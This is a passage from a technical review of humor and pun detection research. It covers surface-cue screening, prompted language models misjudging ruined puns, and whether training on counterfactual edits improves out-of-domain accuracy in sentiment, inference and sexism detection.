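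Missing knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation. Without pretraining on ordinary text, BERT's architecture scored only 52.2% on single headlines, so that pretraining was essential. Mistral-7B, which has far more parameters and was trained on much more text, beat RoBERTa by nearly eight points on the same test. Both results are consistent with knowledge mattering, but pretraining and size also improve grammar, vocabulary and much else.

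Missing knowledge and reliance on surface cues aren't really competing explanations. A detector without the information that Obama's weekly radio address was a recording can't identify what makes a surprise caller funny, so it has only topic and tone to go on. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the knowledge is missing, the developer needs a better pretrained model. If the knowledge is there but fine-tuning didn't train the model to use it, better negative examples might be enough.

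To test this directly, the researcher could put the background sentence "The president's weekly address is a recording" in front of both the joke and its edited version, and check whether the gap between their predicted probabilities of being funny grows. A detector trained on bare headlines might react to any extra sentence, so another pair should get an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

### Screening for particular cues

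Naming the surface cues a detector uses helps show that it relies on them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a largely automatic way to identify such cues for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes cues, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses a statistical test to keep only the cues that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

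The next step is a screen for whether the classifier relies on a cue. It uses counter-evidence texts, which contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one it predicts. If the cue is a question mark and the label is "humorous", these are the serious texts with a question mark. The screen compares how often the classifier wrongly answers "humorous" on them with how often it gives that answer on texts without the cue. For a cue b that predicts label y, the rate on the counter-evidence texts is

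r_present = P(ŷ = y | b is present, correct label ≠ y)

where ŷ is the classifier's answer. The cue passes if this rate is significantly higher than the rate without the cue. Suppose a detector calls 110 of 200 serious tweets with a question mark humorous (55%), and 200 of 500 serious tweets without one (40%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, so the question mark passes.

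A cue that passes the first test may still not be what the classifier responds to, because serious tweets with question marks may share other features, such as a chatty tone. Ravuru and Srivastava add a second test. GPT-4o edits the cue out of a text without changing the correct label, the code that detects the cue confirms that it is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The cue counts as verified if the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls significantly and by more than a set minimum. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their correct label.

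They tried this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same task as SNLI, on comments labelled for toxicity, and on film reviews:

| Task | Cues tested | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 5 | 0 | – |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8 | 0 | – |

All ten MNLI cues passed the screen for both models, so using the screen alone would have included one cue that was not verified for BERT and four that were not verified for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. When an edit left the two sentences with at most two words in common, the predicted probability that the second sentence follows from the first fell by 15 points on average. Training BERT to rely less on the verified cues raised its accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test that targets the overlap cue, which suggests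 the cues mattered.

The cue most strongly linked to a label in the data was "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. It failed the second test for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation. But removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some verified cues did. The cue occurs in only 1% of the pairs with that label, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

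On film reviews, the cues were words like "awesome" and "stupid", and removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. This makes sense because an edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other praise. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still rely on other sentiment words.

None of these tests involved humor, but the screen would suit it well because length, hashtags, question marks and capital letters are easy to detect with code. An unfunned text is also a kind of counter-evidence, since it has most of the joke's features but the opposite label. The Hindi-English test set is small for this, with about 230 non-humorous tweets. If a cue occurs in a quarter of them, the difference in error rates would have to be about 12 points to be significant.

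Topic and style cues are harder to screen for because few can be expressed in a line of code, and Ravuru and Srivastava list them among the shortcuts their method can't find. An edit may also remove more than the cue it targets. The second test is also hard to apply to humor, because it needs an edit that removes the cue but keeps the label. Replacing "God" with "Bob Dylan" removes a possible topic cue, but it also removes the joke.

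## Whether prompted language models fail the same test

A large language model can label jokes from a prompt that describes the task and includes the text. Since this requires no training on a humor dataset, the model can't have learned from the dataset's labels that the negatives all end with a full stop or come from Reuters. But its training text includes many jokes, often in stock forms such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", and it may answer "joke" whenever a text has such a form. It also has to infer where to draw the line between funny and unfunny from a few words of instruction, whereas a fine-tuned classifier learns this from thousands of examples.

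Most tests of prompted models on altered jokes use puns, because a pun usually depends on one word and is easy to remove with a small edit. A homographic pun uses two meanings of the same word, as in "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me". A heterographic pun hints at a different word that sounds similar, as in "I bought a boat because it was for sail".

### How much the question matters

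Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, asked eight models to tell puns from non-puns. The non-puns were mostly proverbs or jokes without wordplay. They used two prompts, one worded to lean slightly towards "pun" and the other towards "non-pun". On the homographic set, Google's Gemini Pro correctly rejected only 16.6% of the non-puns with the pun-leaning prompt, but 67.2% with the other. The share of real puns it recognised fell only from 99.8% to 95.0%. A test using only the pun-leaning prompt would have suggested that the model could hardly tell puns from non-puns.

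GPT-4 Turbo was steadier, at 63.0% and 68.4%, and giving it a definition of puns and six examples raised the lower figure to 75.8%. Xu and colleagues didn't alter any puns, and all eight models are now old, but their results are still a good reason to distrust any failure rate from a single prompt.

### Breaking a pun in four ways

*Pun Unintended* has the most detailed test of prompted models on altered puns. The researchers took 100 puns of each kind and replaced the pun word in four ways, giving 200 intact puns and 800 ruined ones. They added 100 randomly generated sentences to catch models that label everything a pun, and named the 1,100-item set PunBreak.

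One of the puns is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon". It works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on", which long stories do, and because dragons belong in fairy tales.

| Replacement | New ending | What is left of the pun |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the pun word | "to wyvern" | The mythical beast, but not the sound of "drag on" |
| Synonym of the word it evokes | "to prolong" | The complaint about length, but no dragon |
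| Similar-sounding nonsense | "to brag gone" | Roughly the sound, but neither meaning |
| Random word | "to tick" | Nothing |

None of these is quite a normal sentence. Even "prolong", the most sensible, needs an object. The obvious serious ending is "drag on", but a reader can still hear "dragon" in it, so an editor who wanted to remove the pun would need something like "become boring".

The researchers tested seven models with several prompts. The shortest is only a yes-or-no question. Longer ones include a definition of puns, six examples and an instruction to name the pun word and the word it evokes. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers with the prompt that had worked best for it on other pun datasets.

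| Model | Intact puns | Synonym of pun word | Synonym of evoked word | Similar sound | Random word | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 37.3 | 58.7 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 3 (24B) | 88.8 | 29.2 | 44.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 90.5 | 35.2 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 92.8 | 26.3 | 40.5 | 19.2 | 32.7 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 41.8 | 84.7 |
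| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (70B) | 96.3 | 28.8 | 38.8 | 9.7 | 34.3 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.0 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 89.3 |

Only 4 of the 28 scores on ruined puns are above 50%. When a pun and its four ruined versions are counted as one set, contrast consistency is at most 32.5% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Both DeepSeek models reason before answering, yet both accepted more ruined puns than GPT-4o did, so reasoning first evidently didn't solve the problem.

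Still, the edits affected these models far more than the tweet detector, which had a gap of 2.9 points between jokes and edited jokes. GPT-4o classified 92.8% of the intact puns and 53.5% of the ruined ones as puns, a gap of 39 points. Gemini had the smallest gap of the prompted models, at 16 points.

The texts are too different for a close comparison, but the same study includes a better one. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary puns and non-puns, then tested it on part of a dataset called JOKER, with 632 puns and 632 versions with one word changed. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 92.5% on ordinary test data to 65.7%, about the score for labeling every text a pun. GPT-4o's F1 fell only from 87.3% to 83.3%. So at least for puns, prompting a large model worked much better on altered texts than fine-tuning a small one.

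The prompt made a big difference here too. With the bare yes-or-no question, GPT-4o got 99.2% of the intact puns right but an average of only 17% of the ruined ones. A definition and examples raised the second figure to 23%. Having to name the two words raised it to 47%, but accuracy on intact puns fell by six points. Naming both words may help because a ruined pun doesn't contain a good pair. It didn't help every model, though. When Mistral had to give the two words and their meanings, it called about three quarters of the random sentences puns.

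### What the models gave as the pun

When a model accepts a ruined pun, its explanation can show where it went wrong. Five native English speakers checked 80 such explanations from each of three models for four kinds of error, and an explanation could have more than one.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the sentence supports one of the meanings | 66 | 49 | 50 |
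| The two words don't sound or look alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word doesn't have the meaning given | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The models mostly got the meanings of the words right but made mistakes about whether the words fitted the sentence and each other. One explanation treated "wyvern" as a play on "wizen" (to become dry and wrinkled), but "wizen" has nothing to do with fairy tales and doesn't sound much like "wyvern".

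Two other errors are more understandable because the model recovered most of the original joke. The researchers replaced "wurst" with "sausage" in a joke about German sausage jokes being "the wurst", and GPT-4o gave "the sausage" and "the wurst" as the pair. Another item is a question about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would "be worse than his octet". An octet is a byte, and DeepSeek-R1 answered "octet" and "bite". The researchers suspect that models "fix" a broken pun and then judge the repaired version. A person might well recover the joke too, but would probably notice that the new word had spoiled it.

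The researchers also suggest that training on human preferences makes models too likely to agree that a text contains a pun, and that models handle the sounds of words poorly because they process text as tokens. The second idea fits the finding that similar-sounding nonsense was the hardest replacement for six of the seven models. It also fits Xu and colleagues' results for explanations of intact heterographic puns, where Gemini Pro named the evoked word in 42% of its explanations, GPT-4 Turbo in 90%, and people in 97%.

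### Is a ruined pun still a joke?

PunBreak's labels only indicate whether a text is a pun, and a text that isn't one can still be funny. The researchers acknowledge that this can happen when the replacement word is nonsensical. In one altered text, a crow in a telephone booth has no money and has to "make a collect squawk". The original word was presumably "caw", which sounds like "call". "Squawk" doesn't sound like "call", but plenty of people would still take the sentence for a joke.

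PunBreak's labels are uncertain even for testing pun detection. In a pilot round, native speakers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41), and several marked a few of the supposed non-puns as possible puns. The study gives no human score on the set. People may also be stricter than models about what counts as a pun. In *Words at Play* (2026), a test of spoken puns, human evaluators tended to label utterances as non-puns.

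If odd replacements and doubtful labels explained all the errors, the models should do well on altered puns that make ordinary sense. PunnyPattern, a third dataset from the same study, tests this with 600 puns and 600 non-puns in the same six stock forms. For example, replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" turns "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" into a non-pun. The table shows how often each model labeled non-puns as puns in each dataset. The PunnyPattern figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

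| Model | PunBreak, average of four replacements | JOKER | PunnyPattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70% | 34% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | 60% | 36% | 40% |
| Mistral 3 | 59% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 72% | 45% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 52% | 47% |

Every model made far fewer errors on JOKER and PunnyPattern than on PunBreak, so the strangeness of PunBreak's replacements probably explains much of its high error rate. But the remaining errors are hard to blame on nonsense, since "my life became chaotic" is a sensible sentence. A general tendency to answer "pun" doesn't fully explain them either, because with the same prompt, GPT-4o mislabeled only about 2% of the non-puns in an ordinary test set as puns, compared with 25% of non-puns written in a pun's usual form.

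The models therefore seem to react to the form of a joke. That form must be looser than a stock phrase, because the six stock forms occur in only about a tenth of PunBreak's puns. It may be enough for a sentence to set up a double meaning and then end on an unexpected word.

### Jokes with the punchline removed

There is less evidence on jokes other than puns. The closest test to unfunning comes from a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Humor Detection and Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Epprecht, 2025). Epprecht asked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.1 8B whether German and Japanese texts were humorous. At first, the non-humorous texts were everyday sentences from a collection for language learners. The four models together missed only 11 German jokes, and most of their errors were false alarms. DeepSeek had the lowest false-alarm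 rate, at 5% to 7%, and Llama had the highest, at 32%.

Epprecht suspected that the jokes were too easy to recognize by their form, and replaced the everyday sentences with 1,000 passages from film and television subtitles. A program had matched these passages to the jokes on length, number of sentences and punctuation. All four models still recognized nearly all the jokes, but they called many more of the non-jokes humorous than before, and Llama called nearly all of them humorous.

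For the hardest test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote jokes from a sample of 400 in two ways. A "mundane" version keeps the topic but replaces the joke with something literal. A "minimal pair" keeps the setup word for word where possible and changes only the punchline. In one minimal pair, the answer to what is written on a watchmaker's grave changes from "His time has run out" to "Here lies a craftsman". The models again recognized almost all the originals, but their accuracy on the rewritten versions was often around 50% or lower. It was lowest on the minimal pairs, where many models scored far below 50%.

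This looks like strong evidence that the models classify texts by their form, but the labels are doubtful. The prompt defined a text as humorous if its writer meant it to be funny, "even if the joke is bad". Hardly anyone would write a riddle about a watchmaker's grave with the answer "Here lies a craftsman" except as a deliberate anti-joke, so "humorous" is a defensible answer.

Some of the examples that showed Gemini how to remove humor also remain funny. One Japanese riddle asks why a man with tooth decay goes to a skin clinic, and the answer is that he is the dermatologist. In the supposedly serious version, he goes there to have his teeth treated, which is more absurd than the original. If Gemini followed such examples, many of the serious versions it wrote may still be jokes.

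Nobody rated the rewritten texts for humor, so the thesis can't separate the two explanations. A minimal pair keeps more of the joke's form than a mundane version, but it is also more likely to keep some of the humor, and either would make the models do worse on it. The subtitles are slightly better evidence because nobody made them from jokes. However, the program removed only lines with obvious markers such as "haha", so some of the remaining lines could come from comedies.

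### The newest models tested

The newest models in a test of this kind appear to be OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In *Puns Lost in Translation*, Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026) asked them whether French translations of English puns still contained wordplay. A literal translation often ruins a pun while keeping its topic and most of its meaning, much as a minimal edit does. One of the English puns is about a skier who retires because he is "going downhill". A human translator kept the joke by using a French idiom that literally means climbing back up a slope and figuratively means recovering from hardship.

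Native French speakers trained in translation found wordplay in 37% of a set of machine translations from 2023. Gemini reported it in 86% of them and GPT-5.1 in 74%. Gemini agreed with the human labels on 50% of the translations and GPT-5.1 on 54%, while always answering "no wordplay" would have been right 63% of the time. These figures imply that Gemini reported wordplay in nearly four fifths of the translations that had none, and GPT-5.1 in about two thirds. On professional translations, nearly all of which contain wordplay, Gemini agreed with the labels 87% of the time and GPT-5.1 97%.

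Both models therefore still reported puns much too often, at least in French. But a translation isn't a minimal edit, because every word changes. Asking whether a pun has survived also implies that there was one to begin with, and Ermakova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to accept such premises. *I See What You Did There* (2026) reports the same two problems in models that interpret puns in images. These models mistake non-puns for puns because of superficial patterns, and the prompt easily influences their answers.

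OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and these failure rates may not apply to them. Newer work on puns often doesn't test altered jokes. In *PunGraph*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the later GPT-5.5 to help sort 5,730 puns by type, but they tested other models, and only on explaining unaltered puns.

Nobody seems to have given a current model the test that the tweet detector failed. That test would show the model one text at a time, either a joke or an edited version that people have confirmed is serious, and ask whether it is humorous rather than whether it is a pun. The closest result is an F1 of 0.56 on the Unfun headlines, from a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The 97 approved tweet edits already exist, and running a model on them would take minutes. Asking about each text with two prompts biased toward opposite answers, as Xu and colleagues did, would show how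 much of any failure comes from the wording.

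## When training on counterfactual edits helps on new data

Horvitz and colleagues retrained their tweet detector on GPT-4's edits, but tested it only on tweets from the same collection and edited versions of those tweets. Their tests therefore don't show whether such training helps on out-of-domain data, meaning texts from a source or genre absent from training. The best evidence on that question is mixed and comes from other tasks, mainly those using film reviews, sentence pairs and hate speech.

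### Replacing ordinary reviews or adding to them

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on IMDb film reviews, with and without versions that crowd workers had revised to reverse the sentiment. One classifier was a Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
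|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Whether the revised reviews helped BERT on ordinary reviews depends on the comparison. Next to the model trained on 1,700 originals, the combined model gained 1.1 points. But another 1,700 ordinary reviews would have gained it 2.8 points, so choosing revised reviews instead cost 1.7. (That is about eight of the 488 test reviews, so it could be chance.)

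When Kaushik and colleagues added the revised reviews to 19,000 originals, BERT did no worse on ordinary reviews and 5.6 points better on revised ones. Adding edits is safer than replacing ordinary examples with them, because replacement removes some of the variety in the training data. In the tweet detector's training data, edits replaced up to half of the ordinary negatives.

Weaker models can learn less from edits when these are added to a much larger set of ordinary texts. The Bi-LSTM scored 92.0% on revised reviews when they made up half its training data, but 79.5% when they made up 8%. Naive Bayes fell from 91.2% to 48.4%. BERT lost only 1.2 points, so a pretrained model can apparently learn a lot from few edits.

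Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which the follow-up study, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2021), corrected. BERT's accuracy in both studies was:

| Test data | 3,400 original (2020) | Half revised (2020) | 3,400 original (2021) | Half revised (2021) |
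|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

The revised reviews helped in all six comparisons, by 2 to 10 points, even though both training sets were the same size. Other models mostly gained too. The one exception in 2020 was ELMo, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews.

A likely reason is that adding the revised reviews made film genre useless for predicting the label. A simple classifier trained only on the originals treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The crowd workers had no reason to change the genre, so in the combined data "horror" appears equally often with both labels. Film genre is little help in classifying a review of a hairdryer, so a classifier that ignores genre should do better on Amazon reviews.

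All these out-of-domain results come from models trained on 3,400 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues report none for the models trained on 19,000. Their experiment with those models shows that edits can be added without lowering accuracy on ordinary reviews, but not whether the edits still help on new data.

### The same amount of ordinary data

The results for sentence pairs were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on three sets: 1,700 ordinary SNLI pairs, the same pairs plus 6,600 edited versions, and 8,300 ordinary pairs. They tested each model on MNLI, which takes its sentences from ten varied sources.

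Training with the edits gave better results than training on the 1,700 ordinary pairs alone, but no better than training on the 8,300 ordinary pairs. Without the larger ordinary set, the edits would have looked successful. More training data of almost any kind tends to help, so a comparison with the smaller set can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of size.

Comparing training sets of the same size is also the right control in practice, because someone with money for 6,600 new examples has to choose between edits and ordinary texts. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to write a new example as to edit an old one, and conclude that edits have no obvious value as training data for this task. If edits were much cheaper, as they can be when a language model writes them, the fair comparison would be between training sets that cost the same.

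Edited copies add less variety than new texts. The edited training set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

On one test, RoBERTa even did worse after training on the edited set than after training on the 1,700 ordinary pairs alone. The test adds the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. This doesn't change the correct answer, but it introduces a negation, which in SNLI often goes with contradictions. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a probable cause. Among pairs with a negation in the second sentence, contradictions were even more common in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI. Crowd workers had presumably often added a "not" to create a contradiction, which strengthened an existing surface cue.

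The edits did weaken another shortcut. A Bi-LSTM shown only the second sentence of each pair got 60.2% right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% when the training set included Kaushik and colleagues' edits. Removing one known shortcut evidently isn't enough to improve a model on new data.

### Why edits ought to help

Kaushik and colleagues (2021) use a small linear model to explain how training on edits could help. A hidden common cause z affects two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects the label y. In a film review, x₁ might be the amount of praise and x₂ the genre. If the classifier measures x₁ perfectly, least-squares regression gives x₂ a weight of zero.

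In practice, a classifier captures the meaning of a review imperfectly, which the study compares to measuring x₁ with random noise. If σ² is the variance of the noise, and every other variance and coefficient in the model is 1, its formulas simplify to:

weight of x₁ = 3/(3 + 2σ²)

weight of x₂ = σ²/(3 + 2σ²)

Without noise, the weights on praise and genre are 1 and 0. If σ² is 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The classifier therefore relies more on genre when it is worse at detecting praise.

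An editor who reverses the sentiment changes x₁ regardless of z. In the combined data, genre therefore no longer predicts the label, and x₂ gets no weight even if x₁ is measured noisily. The study reaches the same conclusion for a model in which the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines their words.

If people's edits really pick out x₁, scrambling the edited passages should hurt most on new data, and scrambling everything else should do less harm or even help. The researchers replaced one or the other with random words in the training reviews and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

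| Classifier | Scrambled text | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Edited passages | −11 | −28.7 |
| Support vector machine | Everything else | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited passages | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Everything else | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The support vector machine's results matched the prediction. BERT's matched only the weaker form, since scrambling the rest of the review also made it worse on Yelp, though by less than half as much. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers chose the passages by a classifier's attention weights or by gradients, so the human editors had found something those methods missed.

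### Why partial edits can do harm

The model above has only one feature that matters, so an editor can't overlook another. Joshi and He study what happens when there are several. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Robust features, x_r, have the same relation to the label everywhere, while spurious features, x_s, may have a different relation in new data. For a given label, the features vary around these averages:

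x_r: yμ_r

x_s: yμ_s

Ordinary training data give a linear model no way to distinguish the two groups, so it uses both.

A complete edit shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, from the average for one label to the average for the other, and doesn't change the spurious features x_s. If every example appears with its edited version, each value of x_s occurs equally often with both labels. Training then gives x_s no weight and produces the best linear model that uses only robust features, which Joshi and He call the robust model.

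If the editors change only some of the robust features, x_r1, and never touch the others, x_r2, then x_r2 also occurs equally often with both labels. The model therefore drops this useful evidence along with the spurious features.

Whether training on partial edits is better than training on no edits depends on how much of the robust signal the edits cover. Joshi and He assume that the robust and spurious features are equally strong (‖μ_r‖² = ‖μ_s‖² = 1, with unit variances) and that the spurious features carry no information in the test data. They measure error as the average squared difference from the robust model's predictions. Let m be ‖μ_r1‖², the squared norm of the edited features' mean. Since ‖μ_r‖² = 1, m is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. According to their proposition, partial edits are worse than none if m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

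The published proof contains a slip. It leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features, which isn't zero because both depend on the label. With that term restored, the errors are:

no edits: 1/6

partial edits: (1 − m)/(2(1 + m))

Partial edits are then worse if m is below 0.5. Joshi and He's qualitative conclusion still holds, but edits need to cover only half of the robust signal, instead of three quarters, to be worthwhile.

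The threshold also depends on how strong the spurious features are. If ‖μ_s‖² is s, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(1 + s). With s = 3, edits that cover a quarter of the robust signal are enough, because the spurious features hurt accuracy so much. With s = 0.25, the edits have to cover 80%.

Real training sets don't have to pair every text with an edited version. If edited texts make up a share p of the data, the covariance between the label and a feature the edits leave unchanged shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p. It falls to zero when half the data are edited texts, but keeps 80% of its size when a tenth are. The same factor applies to spurious and robust features, so a small share of edited texts limits both the benefit of weakening the spurious ones and the harm of weakening the robust ones.

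### Edit types left out of training

Joshi and He tested the idea on real edits, which they sorted by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions, using only one type of edit, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each test set also contained original pairs and only one type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number words | Negations | Deletions |
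|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on edited data worked worse than training on ordinary data in 11 of the 15 cases where the training and test edits were of different types. The largest loss was 14 points, for a model trained on insertions and tested on negations, although that test set had only 80 examples. Phrase replacements transferred best, probably because they are a broad category.

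On BoolQ's yes/no questions, by contrast, training on one type of edit improved accuracy on other types in 10 of 12 cases. Joshi and He emphasize the two cases where accuracy fell, both for models trained on negations, but the gains were often large. For example, training on word swaps raised accuracy on questions with changed number words from 61.0% to 70.8%.

The share of edits may explain much of this difference. Edits made up half the SNLI training sets, but only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ examples, or 7%. Joshi and He also ran the SNLI experiment with 7,000 examples, 700 of them edits. The largest loss on an unfamiliar type was then only 1.5 points, and models trained on any of the three edited sets did better than models trained on ordinary data on a test that combined all the types. This fits the film review results, since the edits did little harm when the model also had plenty of ordinary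 examples.

RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI also rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. But collecting more edits from crowd workers apparently didn't keep adding new types. Edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI below about 2,000 examples and did worse above that. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

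### If every edit deletes an absurd word

Suppose a developer trains a humor detector on *Onion* headlines and serious versions of them, and every edit deletes or replaces one absurd word, such as "Delicious" in the species headline. The rest of the headline appears with both labels, so the detector learns to ignore it. This keeps the detector from using topic as a cue, but also from learning any source of humor that the editors never changed.

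The detector might then miss "Obama takes surprise caller during weekly radio address", in which no single word is absurd. It might also miss puns, since "interest" is a normal word near "bankers". And it might label a true report of a strange event humorous because it contains an unexpected word. Baranov and colleagues' model trained on FunLines and Humicroedit, which often labeled text with a swapped noun as a joke, probably learned a similar rule.

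In the linear model, if absurd words carried 30% of the robust signal and topic was as strong a cue as all the humor cues combined, training on these edits would raise the error from 0.17 to 0.27. Nobody has measured these quantities for real jokes, so the example only shows that narrow edits could plausibly increase error rather than reduce it.

Some evidence of humor is also hard to classify as robust or spurious. A riddle's question-and-answer form is good evidence of a joke on most websites, but it usually remains after unfunning. Training on pairs teaches a detector to ignore the form, which helps on edited jokes but could reduce accuracy on other text. This may be one reason the retrained tweet detector recognized fewer ordinary jokes.

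Editors can avoid some of these problems by sometimes keeping the absurd word and changing what makes it absurd. For example, they can change "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" to "Chefs Discover Delicious New Recipe", a serious headline that keeps "Delicious". A detector trained on both kinds of edit has to use that word in combination with "Scientists" and "Species" rather than by itself. Edits that keep the absurd word are larger, so a rule that always prefers the smallest edit would exclude them.

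### False alarms in sexism and hate speech detection

The closest parallel to unfunning is research on sexism, because crowd workers edited sexist posts to make them harmless but didn't do the reverse. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on half sexist posts, a quarter ordinary harmless posts and a quarter edited posts. The tweet detector's training data had a similar mix when edits replaced half its negatives.

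They tested the model on posts that contain gendered words, some from another dataset and some from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. The table gives the share of posts that BERT labelled sexist.

| Test posts | Training data | Sexist posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | Ordinary | 36% | 16% |
| Another dataset | With edits | 67% | 37% |
| HateCheck, posts about women | Ordinary | 43% | 32% |
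| HateCheck, posts about women | With edits | 59% | 49% |

F1 rose on both test sets, from 0.57 to 0.65 on the first and from 0.49 to 0.53 on HateCheck. On the first, the gap between the two rates also grew, from 20 points to 30, so the model had become better at telling sexist posts from non-sexist ones. On HateCheck the gap stayed at about 10 points, and F1 rose only because the model called more posts sexist.

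Sen and colleagues suggest that training on the edits made the model rely too much on gendered words. An editor can often make a sexist post harmless by replacing the word that names its target, so that word appears to determine the label. But people also use such words in harmless posts, including reports of sexism they have faced. On HateCheck, models trained on edits that changed gendered or identity words raised the most false alarms. For hate speech, combining these edits with other kinds, such as added negations, reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

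Edits don't always have this effect. One hate speech model was trained on edits in both directions, from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful. On HateCheck, it had fewer false alarms than a model trained on ordinary data (8% against 24%) and missed less hate speech. On posts from another dataset, however, it had more false alarms (43% against 36%), so editing in both directions may help but evidently doesn't solve the problem.

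### Edits written by programs and language models

Early automatic edits often made poor training data. In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues tried four programs that rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment. When BERT was trained on the original reviews and the rewrites, its accuracy on Amazon reviews ranged from 61.8% to 78.4%, below the 80.0% it reached with the same amount of ordinary data. With the human edits instead of the automatic ones, it reached 83.3%.

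Language models narrowed this gap. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared edits by people, ChatGPT and two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, using training sets of equal size. They trained RoBERTa to detect sexism or hate speech and tested it on several other datasets. Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, with ChatGPT's close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best.

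Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did much worse, mainly because their edits often failed to change the correct label. For example, Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is garbled and still sexist. Sen and colleagues left the machine edits unchecked to see how well a fully automatic process would work, and they recommend having people check the labels.

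Many of the GPT-3 edits in Dixit and colleagues' *CORE* were mislabelled, but training on them still improved results on other datasets. CORE retrieves related text before it edits, which may have added enough new vocabulary to outweigh the errors. This is a guess, and it would be unwise to rely on it for humor, where a mislabelled edit trains the detector to treat a joke as serious.

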